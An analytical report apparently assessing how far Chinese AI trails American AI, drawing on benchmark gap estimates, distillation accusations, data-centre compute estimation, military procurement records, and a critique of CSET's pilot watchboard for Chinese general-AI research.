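By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of tests. On one mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked those on which DeepSeek did badly, but outsiders cannot repeat the unpublished tests.

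Politics is another reason for caution. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's finding of a widening gap with independent measurements in which the gap stayed roughly constant. But CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2 were more favorable to China. CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

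A British test produced a similar result on cyber tasks. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older.

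The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. DeepSeek's gap on this test must therefore be more than seven months, despite the headline range. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

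In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, regardless of country. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

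"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average gap would have been six months, two months longer than under the rule it used.

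**The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between countries.** OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models closed. The best open model can be American, as in the years when Meta's Llama models led the field, and a country's best model may be one that nobody outside the company can use. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The four-month figure is the wrong number to cite for how far China trails the United States.

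| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models of any country, on many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models, on the same index | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
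| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their strongest closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

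It is unclear from more recent figures whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months was down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The gap has not necessarily widened again, since the two organisations use different tests.

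Percentages can make the same gap look much smaller. In October 2026, The Business Times reported in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence had found the best Chinese models trailing by 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Four days later, the state-owned newspaper China Daily also reported a 3% gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

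The 3% comes from LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a small difference there can hide a larger one on harder work. On 27 November, less than two months after the 3% figure, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) said that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

The reception of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, shows how much judgments of a model depend on the task tested. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. It cited Kimi's rise above leading American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website.

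The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) gave a very different impression. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because designing a web page and breaking into a browser are different skills. The two institutes ran only a few tests and did not express the gap in months.

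### Does a score show a country's own research?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use. If the competitor is in another country, distillation also makes the capability gap between the two countries harder to interpret, because a high score may partly reflect research done in the other country.

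On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

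CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that, according to the agencies, the companies used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around American restrictions on where customers may be located. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The agencies' most far-reaching claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

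China rejected the accusation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, AP reported. She also called for more cooperation between the two countries. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the US allegations of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

The public evidence that distillation took place is much stronger than the evidence for how much it contributed to Chinese models. Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If accurate, this shows a large effort, but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about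 the disclosures as a whole. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nevertheless concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and Beijing has an interest in denying it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that test scores might help show whether Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's answers. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyber ones. Training on Claude's answers would explain the gap, because Anthropic blocks advanced questions about cyberattacks, so the model would have seen few good answers to them.

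The argument is plausible, but GLM-5.2 does not fit it well. The agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier on cyber tasks than overall. Kimi K3 could also be weak because Moonshot spent less effort on this skill. Better evidence might come if American companies cut off access. If the accused firms then slowed down sharply while other Chinese developers did not, the agencies' claim would be more credible. Ahmed names a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, but export controls are another, so their effects will be hard to separate.

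How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. A bank that fears a cyberattack should care what the attacker's model can do, wherever the model learned it. But a diplomat can't tell from the score whether Chinese laboratories could keep up without access to American models.

### From a building to an estimate of computing power

A released model also allows outsiders to estimate how much computing its developer used to train it. A common rule of thumb is:

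training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

Outsiders can estimate the computation used in training more confidently for China's open models than for America's closed ones. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, and that the model used 37 billion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns, for each token. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches Epoch AI's data. Epoch labels that estimate "confident", but labels its estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 "speculative".

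The formula leaves out failed attempts, smaller experiments and any computing that somebody else did to produce answers used for distillation. It also describes only a model that already exists. If a government wants to know what a rival could train next year, analysts have to look for the hardware.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide completely because they use so much electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Epoch AI's work on frontier data centres combines satellite images, permits and company statements. An analyst using this approach would go through roughly these steps:

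1. Find the site and its owner through planning applications, land sales, company announcements or local news.
2. Compare satellite images from different dates to see which buildings are finished.
3. Count the cooling units outside, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove.
4. Check the result against the power supply, including substations, gas turbines and permits for backup generators.
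5. Divide the power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server.

If the images show 200 cooling units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, the units can remove 300 megawatts in total. If a fifth are spares, the computers probably use at most 240 megawatts. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so the site could hold around 170,000 of them. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips could do the computation needed to train DeepSeek V3 in about 14 hours.

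Every step of this invented example can go wrong. The owner may have installed cooling for a later expansion, or may not have received all the chips. The type of chip affects the final figure most, but it can't be seen from outside the building. If the chips did half as much computation per watt as assumed, the site would have half the estimated computing power, even if the electricity estimate were perfect.

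China is harder to cover than the United States. Epoch began its data-centre project with large US sites, where analysts can check overhead images against permits and company announcements. From good results there, analysts can infer little about the error for a Chinese site with fewer public documents and an unknown tenant. An image may show a data centre without showing whether it trains AI models, stores video or stands half empty. Monitoring would be harder still if a government were trying to conceal a site that breached an agreement.

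National totals are therefore rough. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim collected public information on about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. They estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published more than a year later, gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power. American companies built quickly in the meantime, but missing Chinese sites and different definitions could also explain some of the difference. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, which a count by location credits to the host country.

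### What tenders show about military AI

Armies often have to say what they want when they buy from outside suppliers. A procurement notice may list the buyer, the equipment, the price and eventually the winning supplier, so it is better evidence of a military unit's practical interests than a speech about the future of war.

CSET has used such notices to study the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. The PLA was buying AI for autonomous vehicles, analysis of surveillance data, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare and training simulations, among other things. The report estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

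Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, rather than large state-owned arms manufacturers, and only 8% appeared on American sanctions or export-control lists. An analyst who watched only the well-known arms companies would have missed most of the suppliers.

A later CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes linked to the military remained the leading suppliers, but newer private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. The difference between this total and the earlier study's 343 can't show that military purchases of AI multiplied, because the studies covered periods of different lengths and selected their records differently.

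Both studies are also biased towards purchases the PLA was willing to publish. Secret programmes and work done inside military laboratories may never appear. A contract also does not show that the equipment works. A unit that buys "intelligent" software may receive an ordinary program with a fashionable label, and a notice for a training simulator is weak evidence of how the army would fight.

### How to read an official plan

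Chinese plans are useful because officials write down their aims years in advance. In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan. Analysts can use it to learn which technologies officials favour and what local governments will want to be seen supporting. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that observers often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

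Government investment funds show how far official targets can exceed the money raised. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, found that by early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 funds to attract public and private money into favoured industries. The funds aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan but had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43% of their target. AI was only one of the industries they supported, so even 4.76 trillion yuan is far too high an estimate of spending on AI.

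Spending, in turn, may not produce much. In 2025, Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that China had built hundreds of AI data centres and that many were unused. Chinese media had reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were idle. Anyone who counted those data centres as working capacity would have badly overestimated China's AI capability, the second mistake Qian describes.

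Official targets can be hard to check. One goal of the 2017 plan was for some Chinese AI technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level by 2025. A Chinese official could point to the number of AI papers and declare success. An American could answer that every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States. The plan does not specify which measure to use, so an analyst has to choose one and explain why before judging the results.

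Plans can also make events look more coordinated than they were. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. But companies have their own reasons to release models, such as winning users when they have less computing power than American rivals. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would look for instructions or funding that preceded the releases, and check whether companies without state support behaved differently.

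## How is a monitoring system built, and how well has one worked?

To use papers, grants, tenders and official plans together, an analyst needs a system that links them, so that she can trace a grant to a scientist, the scientist to an institute, and the institute to a new computing centre. CSET's pilot "watchboard" for Chinese work on general AI is one of the few such systems that outsiders can examine in detail. Its designers published their search terms, their method and an embarrassing failure, and enough time has passed to compare their picture of Chinese AI with what has happened since.

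### From a spreadsheet to an alert

In July 2022 Hannas and colleagues started with a list of 30 entries for Chinese institutions, ten for each of three routes they thought China might take to general AI. The routes were mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI (which borrows from the structure of the brain), and brain-computer interfaces together with chips that imitate nerve cells. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears twice, so the list names 29 institutions.

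The team then added the names of Chinese presenters at conferences on general AI since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired research, and authors in Chinese journals. They confirmed the scientists' jobs from their email addresses. They put all of this into spreadsheets and then into a relational database, which keeps people and organisations in separate tables and records the links between them. If a professor writes a paper with Huawei engineers, an analyst can search the database for anyone else who has worked with either side.

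The accuracy of such a database depends on entity resolution, the work of deciding which records refer to the same person. This is unusually hard for Chinese names. A name in Chinese characters usually identifies its owner well, but English-language journals print it in the Latin alphabet, where many different characters are spelled the same way, and often cut the given name to initials. Zhu Songchun, a leading AI scientist in Beijing, can appear as "Zhu, S.C." or just "Zhu, S." Without the characters, a database can list one scientist as two people or combine two scientists into one record. In *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a follow-up study from July 2023, CSET could not find the characters for 30% of the first authors of English-language papers, even though one member of the team had written a book on the problem.

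The team also drew up three lists to decide what the system should look for:

- 31 general signs of progress, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, specialists returning from abroad, a burst of articles defining "intelligence", and a rise in the breeding of laboratory monkeys.
- 20 research topics, such as whole-brain emulation, training AI in artificial environments, and machine learning that reuses old skills.
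- More than 100 keywords, most of them in both English and Chinese.

Analysts use the signs and topics to decide where to look and to think of new keywords. The software periodically searches for the keywords in the project's own database, CSET's merged collection of scientific papers, and the internet, including news feeds from Google News and LexisNexis. It removes duplicates, filters the results for relevance and alerts an analyst, who decides whether to add anything to the database. Hannas and colleagues planned to keep the list at 100 to 200 terms, including the names of selected scientists, and to survey AI experts on which terms should count most.

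Some of the signs are ambiguous. AI safety research, for example, appears among both the general signs and the research topics, presumably because a laboratory that studies how to control general AI may expect to build it. A government that funded safety research to reassure its rivals would therefore show the same sign as one close to a breakthrough.

The keyword list also has plain mistakes. "Architecture search", a technique in which software designs neural networks, became 建筑搜索, which refers to the architecture of buildings and would return papers about them. "Intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself, became 知识爆炸, or "knowledge explosion". AI researchers use RSI to mean recursive self-improvement, but the list also spells it out as "relative strength index", a measure that share traders use, and searching for that would return papers on stock prices.

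A bigger problem is that the list has entries for "brain transplant" and "mind uploading" but none for "large language model", "pre-trained model" or "transformer". Yet Hannas and colleagues described several Chinese language models elsewhere in the same publication. They called the lists a first attempt and invited experts to improve them. In the 2023 study, CSET tested its translations before using them.

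They proposed a staff of 11 to run all this. Six would be Chinese linguists, who would collect, check and write up material. The others would be a database manager, a software engineer, an editor who could also handle graphics, a project manager and someone to keep in touch with outside experts. They thought this was enough to give timely warnings about one field in one country. The operation would be far smaller than the national centre that CSET has proposed, but in 2022 even the pilot had no permanent owner or funding.

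### How CSET chose 850 papers

Much of the 2022 list rested on what Chinese institutions said about themselves. In the 2023 study, CSET checked those claims against what Chinese scientists had published from 2018 to 2022. The method has eight steps:

1. Write search terms in Chinese and English that cover the field.
2. Run them on the internet and in collections of academic journals.
3. Have experts discard the papers that don't belong.
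4. Search again, using the authors, laboratories and funding codes of the papers that remain.
5. Merge the results and resolve the names of people and institutions.
6. Have experts assess the content and its quality.
7. Identify the most important people and institutions.
8. Judge where the field is going.

The second search matters a great deal, because by CSET's estimate it can double the number of papers. The first round produced about 500, on twelve topics including memory, reasoning, perception and robotics. CSET couldn't look up every author, so it used a scoring rule to choose which papers to follow up:

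score = 2 × expert + journal + funder + citations + downloads

CSET scored papers on five criteria and followed up those that scored at least 3 out of 6. A paper earned two points if CSET's expert judged it significant, and one point if its funding came from a national ministry or one of two national science funds. It earned another point for each of journal rank, citations and downloads in which it was in the top half. A paper the expert approved therefore needed one more point, while a paper the expert had passed over could still qualify by meeting three of the other four criteria.

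About a third of the papers passed. CSET then searched for their authors' other work, which added about 130 papers, and removed irrelevant ones, leaving 506. More searches, including one for leading scientists CSET had already identified, brought the total to 850.

The rule probably favoured state-funded academics, because the funding point required government money, and the journal ranks and download counts came from China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the Chinese journal database. An engineer at a young company who just posted a paper online needed both the expert's approval and many citations to reach 3 points. The rule determined whose other papers CSET looked for, but it did not directly select the 850 papers.

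CSET concluded that China is genuinely working toward general AI. Chinese scientists had published on all twelve topics, and the papers had more than 2,000 authors, so interest extended well beyond a few enthusiasts. Foreign partners helped but did not drive the work. The most common foreign affiliation was American, on 66 papers, many of which were linked to one laboratory director who had moved from Los Angeles to Beijing.

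The study also found that the research was concentrated in Beijing, but it overstated the concentration. CSET credits five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, "or 70 percent" of the total. It got 587 by adding the five institutions' separate counts, so a paper by authors at both Peking University and Tsinghua counts twice. The 370 Chinese institutions in the study averaged 3.9 papers each, so the 850 papers were counted about 1,440 times in all, and the five Beijing institutions account for about 41% of those counts. Beijing is still far ahead of any other city, but the share of papers involving one of the five is probably well below 70%.

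The claim that the study confirmed the earlier list has a similar problem. Of the 20 institutions listed in 2022 for mainstream or brain-inspired AI, 17 turned up again, with an average of 25 papers each. But CSET had searched for scientists it already knew and browsed the websites of Chinese AI institutes, a method that favored finding institutions it already knew.

The study supports the modest conclusion that many capable Chinese scientists work on problems relevant to general AI. It can't show what share of Chinese AI research this is, because CSET deliberately left out thousands of papers on routine applications. It also can't show that China is unusual, because CSET did not collect American papers for comparison. American universities would surely fill the same twelve categories. CSET acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce its experts' choices, and that it lacked access to the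 full texts of Chinese theses, whose titles suggested they were on topic more often than journal articles.

Translators render 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese phrase for "general AI", as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says the Chinese term is about development goals such as higher manufacturing productivity, not about rivalling human thought. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that only American companies are in that race.

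Hannas and Chang reject this distinction. In an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they said their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often side by side. This is decent evidence about scientists' writing, but weaker evidence about a city government that promises to support 通用人工智能 and may mean better factory software. An analyst has to read the government's documents to know which it means, so more frequent use of the phrase should not count as a warning by itself.

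### Xiamen: the programme that came back

Hannas and colleagues tested their pilot on two cases, which they described as a success and a failure. The success was Xiamen University, where Hugo de Garis had led a project to build an artificial brain from 2008 to 2011. Seth Baum's 2017 worldwide survey of general AI projects omitted Xiamen, as did his update a few years later. But the project had involved 20 people, and several were still at the university.

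In 2021 Hannas and colleagues searched their database and the internet to see what had become of it. They found that Xiamen had opened a new Institute of Artificial Intelligence with unusually many tenured and tenure-track posts. One of its professors had called "catastrophic forgetting", in which an AI system loses old skills as it learns new ones, the key problem for general AI. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", was a visiting professor elsewhere in the university. The number of papers Xiamen published on general AI had dipped after de Garis's project ended, then recovered. Its researchers had also written 93 papers with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, and 51 with Baidu, Alibaba and the Institute of Automation.

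They concluded from this that general AI research had "likely" returned to Xiamen. They admitted they had not found a "hot" programme, but thought this made little difference.

Most of this evidence would fit any large Chinese university with an ambitious AI department, which would probably have a new institute, joint papers with Tencent, and at least one professor who talks about general AI. The joint papers may not have been about general AI. A better test would be to run the same searches on ten similar universities. If nine of them matched, the alarm about Xiamen would mean very little. In the 2023 study, Xiamen was not among the 12 institutions with the most papers, the last of which had 35. This suggests that the revived programme was not large, though it doesn't refute the finding.

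### Wuhan: the centre that nobody noticed

The monitoring failed in Wuhan, an inland city more than 700 miles from Beijing. In May 2021 the Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Computing Center opened, and the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a plan to build a general AI platform in the city. In July the Institute presented Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and sound and relies on the new centre for computing. Hannas and colleagues missed the May announcements. When they later noticed what was happening, they went back to see whether they should have expected it.

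The team found that it already had some of the evidence. In 2020 it had compiled grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation for research connecting AI and the brain. The 118 ordinary grants for 2018 and 2019 came to $13.7 million. The team had left two other grants, of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, out of the totals as outliers because they were so large. Both went to professors at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and together they were worth almost as much as the other 118 combined.

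A statistician estimating the typical grant is right to exclude one almost 90 times the average, but a warning system is meant to find surprises, so its analysts should examine that grant first. A simple rule could have sent both grants to a human reader before anyone removed them from the totals.

The publication data are less convincing. When the team ranked Chinese institutions by AI papers in Chinese journals for 2020, three of the top 20 were in Wuhan. Wuhan University's School of Information Management ranked second, with 1,249 papers, but it had ranked first in 2015, and it may well publish more about databases and libraries than about general AI. The other two had climbed from 42nd to 17th and from 25th to 20th. Renmin University in Beijing had climbed from 80th to seventh, so an alarm based on rapid climbs would have flagged it first, although nobody has suggested that it was secretly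 becoming a centre of general AI.

So hindsight makes the case look clearer than it was. The team knew what had happened in Wuhan and searched for signs of it. They might have found as many signs for several other cities where nothing much followed. The grants are the best evidence that a real signal was missed, but they funded brain imaging, so they were a sign of AI work only if brain research was going to lead to AI.

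Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) studied the city again in *Wuhan's AI Development* and concluded that it had become a test bed for general AI. Peking University had opened an institute there in November 2022 to build a "social simulator", a model of city life populated by software agents, which officials hope to use in governing. The project is also meant to make AI more intelligent by having it interact with a realistic environment, an approach researchers call embodiment. Hannas, Chang and Chou thought the project might matter far more than DeepSeek's early work.

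Many of their figures come from local newspapers and governments, which have a reason to promote Wuhan. One is a projection that the city's computing capacity would reach 30 exaflops (30 billion billion operations per second) in 2025. The December 2024 newspaper headline they cite for it gives the whole province just over 10 exaflops. To meet the projection, Wuhan alone would have had to reach almost three times that provincial total within about a year.

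The city's AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops of computing power in September 2024. At 40% of that speed, the centre would need about eight months to do the computation used to train DeepSeek V3. It is powerful enough for serious research, but one wouldn't expect a country to train its best models there. The team missed a real investment in local AI, but it is still unknown whether they missed the start of general AI.

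### Who was missing from the list?

A tougher test is whether the 2022 list included the developers that mattered later. By June 2026, at least seven Chinese developers had strong models, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). The six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September 2026 are a reasonable sample, because together they built most of the Chinese models that worried American officials.

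| Developer | Founded | On the 2022 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 1999 | Yes, through its research arm |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | 2019 | No, though its founder appears under another institute |
| MiniMax | 2021 | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 2023 | No |
| StepFun | 2023 | No |

Only one of the six was on the list. It included Baidu, Tencent and Huawei but not ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and another major AI developer. Hannas and colleagues never claimed that the list was complete, and three of the six companies did not exist yet. But MiniMax and Z.ai did, and a monitoring system is supposed to detect new entrants.

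The list came closest with Z.ai, whose founder, Tang Jie, appears under the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Hannas and colleagues placed the academy among the brain-inspired institutes even though it had built a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2021 Tang and Yang Zhilin, who went on to found Moonshot, co-wrote a paper on controlling the output of language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one of 24 examples of work on the models' weaknesses.

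A search for Tang's co-authors in 2022 would have returned Yang among many others, with nothing to mark him as a future founder. But if the system had stored all their names, it could have alerted an analyst when one of them started a company. When research moves into start-ups, following people works better than following institutions, because the researchers can be tracked before their companies exist.

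DeepSeek should have been even easier to spot. The 2022 list includes "expressions of intent" among its general signs, and DeepSeek described itself on Hugging Face as dedicated to making artificial general intelligence a reality. Regularly searching that website for "AGI" would have found a match. This suggests that the pilot's design was partly sound and its main weakness was that nobody had paid to run it continuously. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas and colleagues similarly argue, more broadly, that DeepSeek's rise showed the United States and its allies had no reliable way to track Chinese AI.

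Better funding would not have fixed the list's emphasis on the brain. Twenty of the 30 entries were for brain-inspired research, brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips. Hannas and colleagues had some reason for this, since 74% of the Chinese AI researchers they surveyed in 2020 said that brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI. But they also wrote that mainstream machine learning received most of the money and attention, in China as elsewhere, and their list did not reflect that. An analyst who followed the list's proportions would have spent two-thirds of her time on fields that produced none of the six companies' leading models.

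They did better on other points. They predicted that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun directs, would be copied first in Shanghai and then in the provinces. Within months Peking University opened its institute in Wuhan with Zhu as chief scientist, so the model did spread, though apparently not in the order they predicted. Their 2022 list of research topics also included embodiment, which had entered the Chinese government's annual work report by 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

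### What the authors concluded later

The success of language models did not change the authors' views about the brain. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, published in January 2025, argued that such models lack a real mechanism for reasoning and may never lead to general AI. It warned that American companies had bet almost everything on one approach while China was funding several, and it urged the US government to support alternatives. The main text does not mention DeepSeek, whose language model alarmed American investors that same month.

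Their evidence for China's doubts came from public statements and papers. They searched for work that mentioned both general AI and language models, found 78 papers, discarded 15 as off topic, and highlighted the 24 above. They were looking for critics and did not count supporters, so the evidence shows that prominent Chinese scientists have doubts, but not how common those doubts are. Some of the critics also had a stake in the answer. Zhu, for example, who compared progress in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon, runs an institute founded on a rival approach.

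The most instructive case is Tang Jie, who said that making models larger would not guarantee general AI and that human-level AI would need to act in the physical world. But he also said that scaling still had a long way to go, and his company kept building language models. An analyst who knows a scientist's sincere opinion about the final route to general AI may still learn little from it about what his laboratory will release next year.

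*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on embodiment than their earlier work, and describes robots, drones and vehicles as a critical path to general AI. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that 30% to 40% of China's state spending on general AI may go to alternatives to large language models. He based this estimate on the number of funding items in official documents, not their amounts, and acknowledged that nobody knows the exact figures.

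They may still be right that general AI needs a body or a more brain-like design. But people who monitor a rival's research need to separate what they think will work from what the rival is building. The December 2025 report recommends that the United States and its allies benchmark China's claims. This would help because analysts could compare an institute's account of its own progress with the results of testing its robots or models.

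### What can language models automate?

In 2023 CSET concluded that it could not keep reading and sorting papers by hand at this scale. Language models can now do much of that work. They can translate and summarise documents, pull out names and funders, suggest search terms and sort papers by topic. Knight, a single journalist, went through 5,290 conference papers using Codex, a tool that CSET's team did not have. Language models would also save time for the six linguists in the proposed staff of 11 and would probably catch a mistake like the search for buildings.

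It is harder to say how often they would make mistakes in this job. CSET's 2022 and 2023 publications give no rate of missed papers or false alarms, even for the original system. The closest figure to a measured error rate is the 30% of names that the team could not match, but people did that matching.

A model with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when relevant papers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 papers in a collection of 100,000 are relevant. A model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will return 900 relevant papers and 4,950 irrelevant ones, so about 85% of its alerts will be false. The model would still be useful, because an analyst could read 5,850 papers instead of 100,000. But she would never see the 100 relevant papers it missed, which could easily include the unfamiliar work that a warning system is meant to find.

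She can estimate the damage by having experts label a random sample of papers, including some that the model rejected, and comparing their choices with the model's. She should do this separately for Chinese and English, and repeat it when she changes the model or the search terms.

Names need more caution than topics. A language model can translate a Chinese abstract because the abstract contains the meaning, but it can't determine the Chinese characters in a name from "Zhu, S." alone. It may supply a plausible name anyway, which is worse than leaving the database field blank, because an analyst can see a blank and look up the answer.

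## How wrong can a picture drawn from public sources be?

Most errors in open-source monitoring are harder to notice than a blank field in a database. If a laboratory keeps its best model secret, a table comparing two countries' models will look complete without it. Some errors have a known direction. Secrecy makes a rival look weaker than it is, while boasts and padded paper counts make it look stronger, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

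### What laboratories hold back

OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The company finished Voice Engine, its speech generator, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024.

In a more recent case, Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Anthropic reported that the preview version made its staff four times as productive on average, a figure outsiders can't check. In November 2026 the company was still giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

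These delays distort the capability gap in months. Analysts usually compare release dates, so what they measure is:

measured gap = true gap + Chinese delay − American delay

Suppose an American company waits six months to release a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable one a month after finishing it. If the Chinese release comes seven months after the American one, the Chinese company reached that level twelve months after the American company. If Chinese companies then started to wait six months as well, the measured gap between releases would grow from seven months to twelve, although nobody's research had slowed.

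Chinese companies have started to withhold some weights and capabilities from their public releases. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A test that finds Hy4 bad at hacking is therefore accurate for the public model but reveals little about what Tencent could build.

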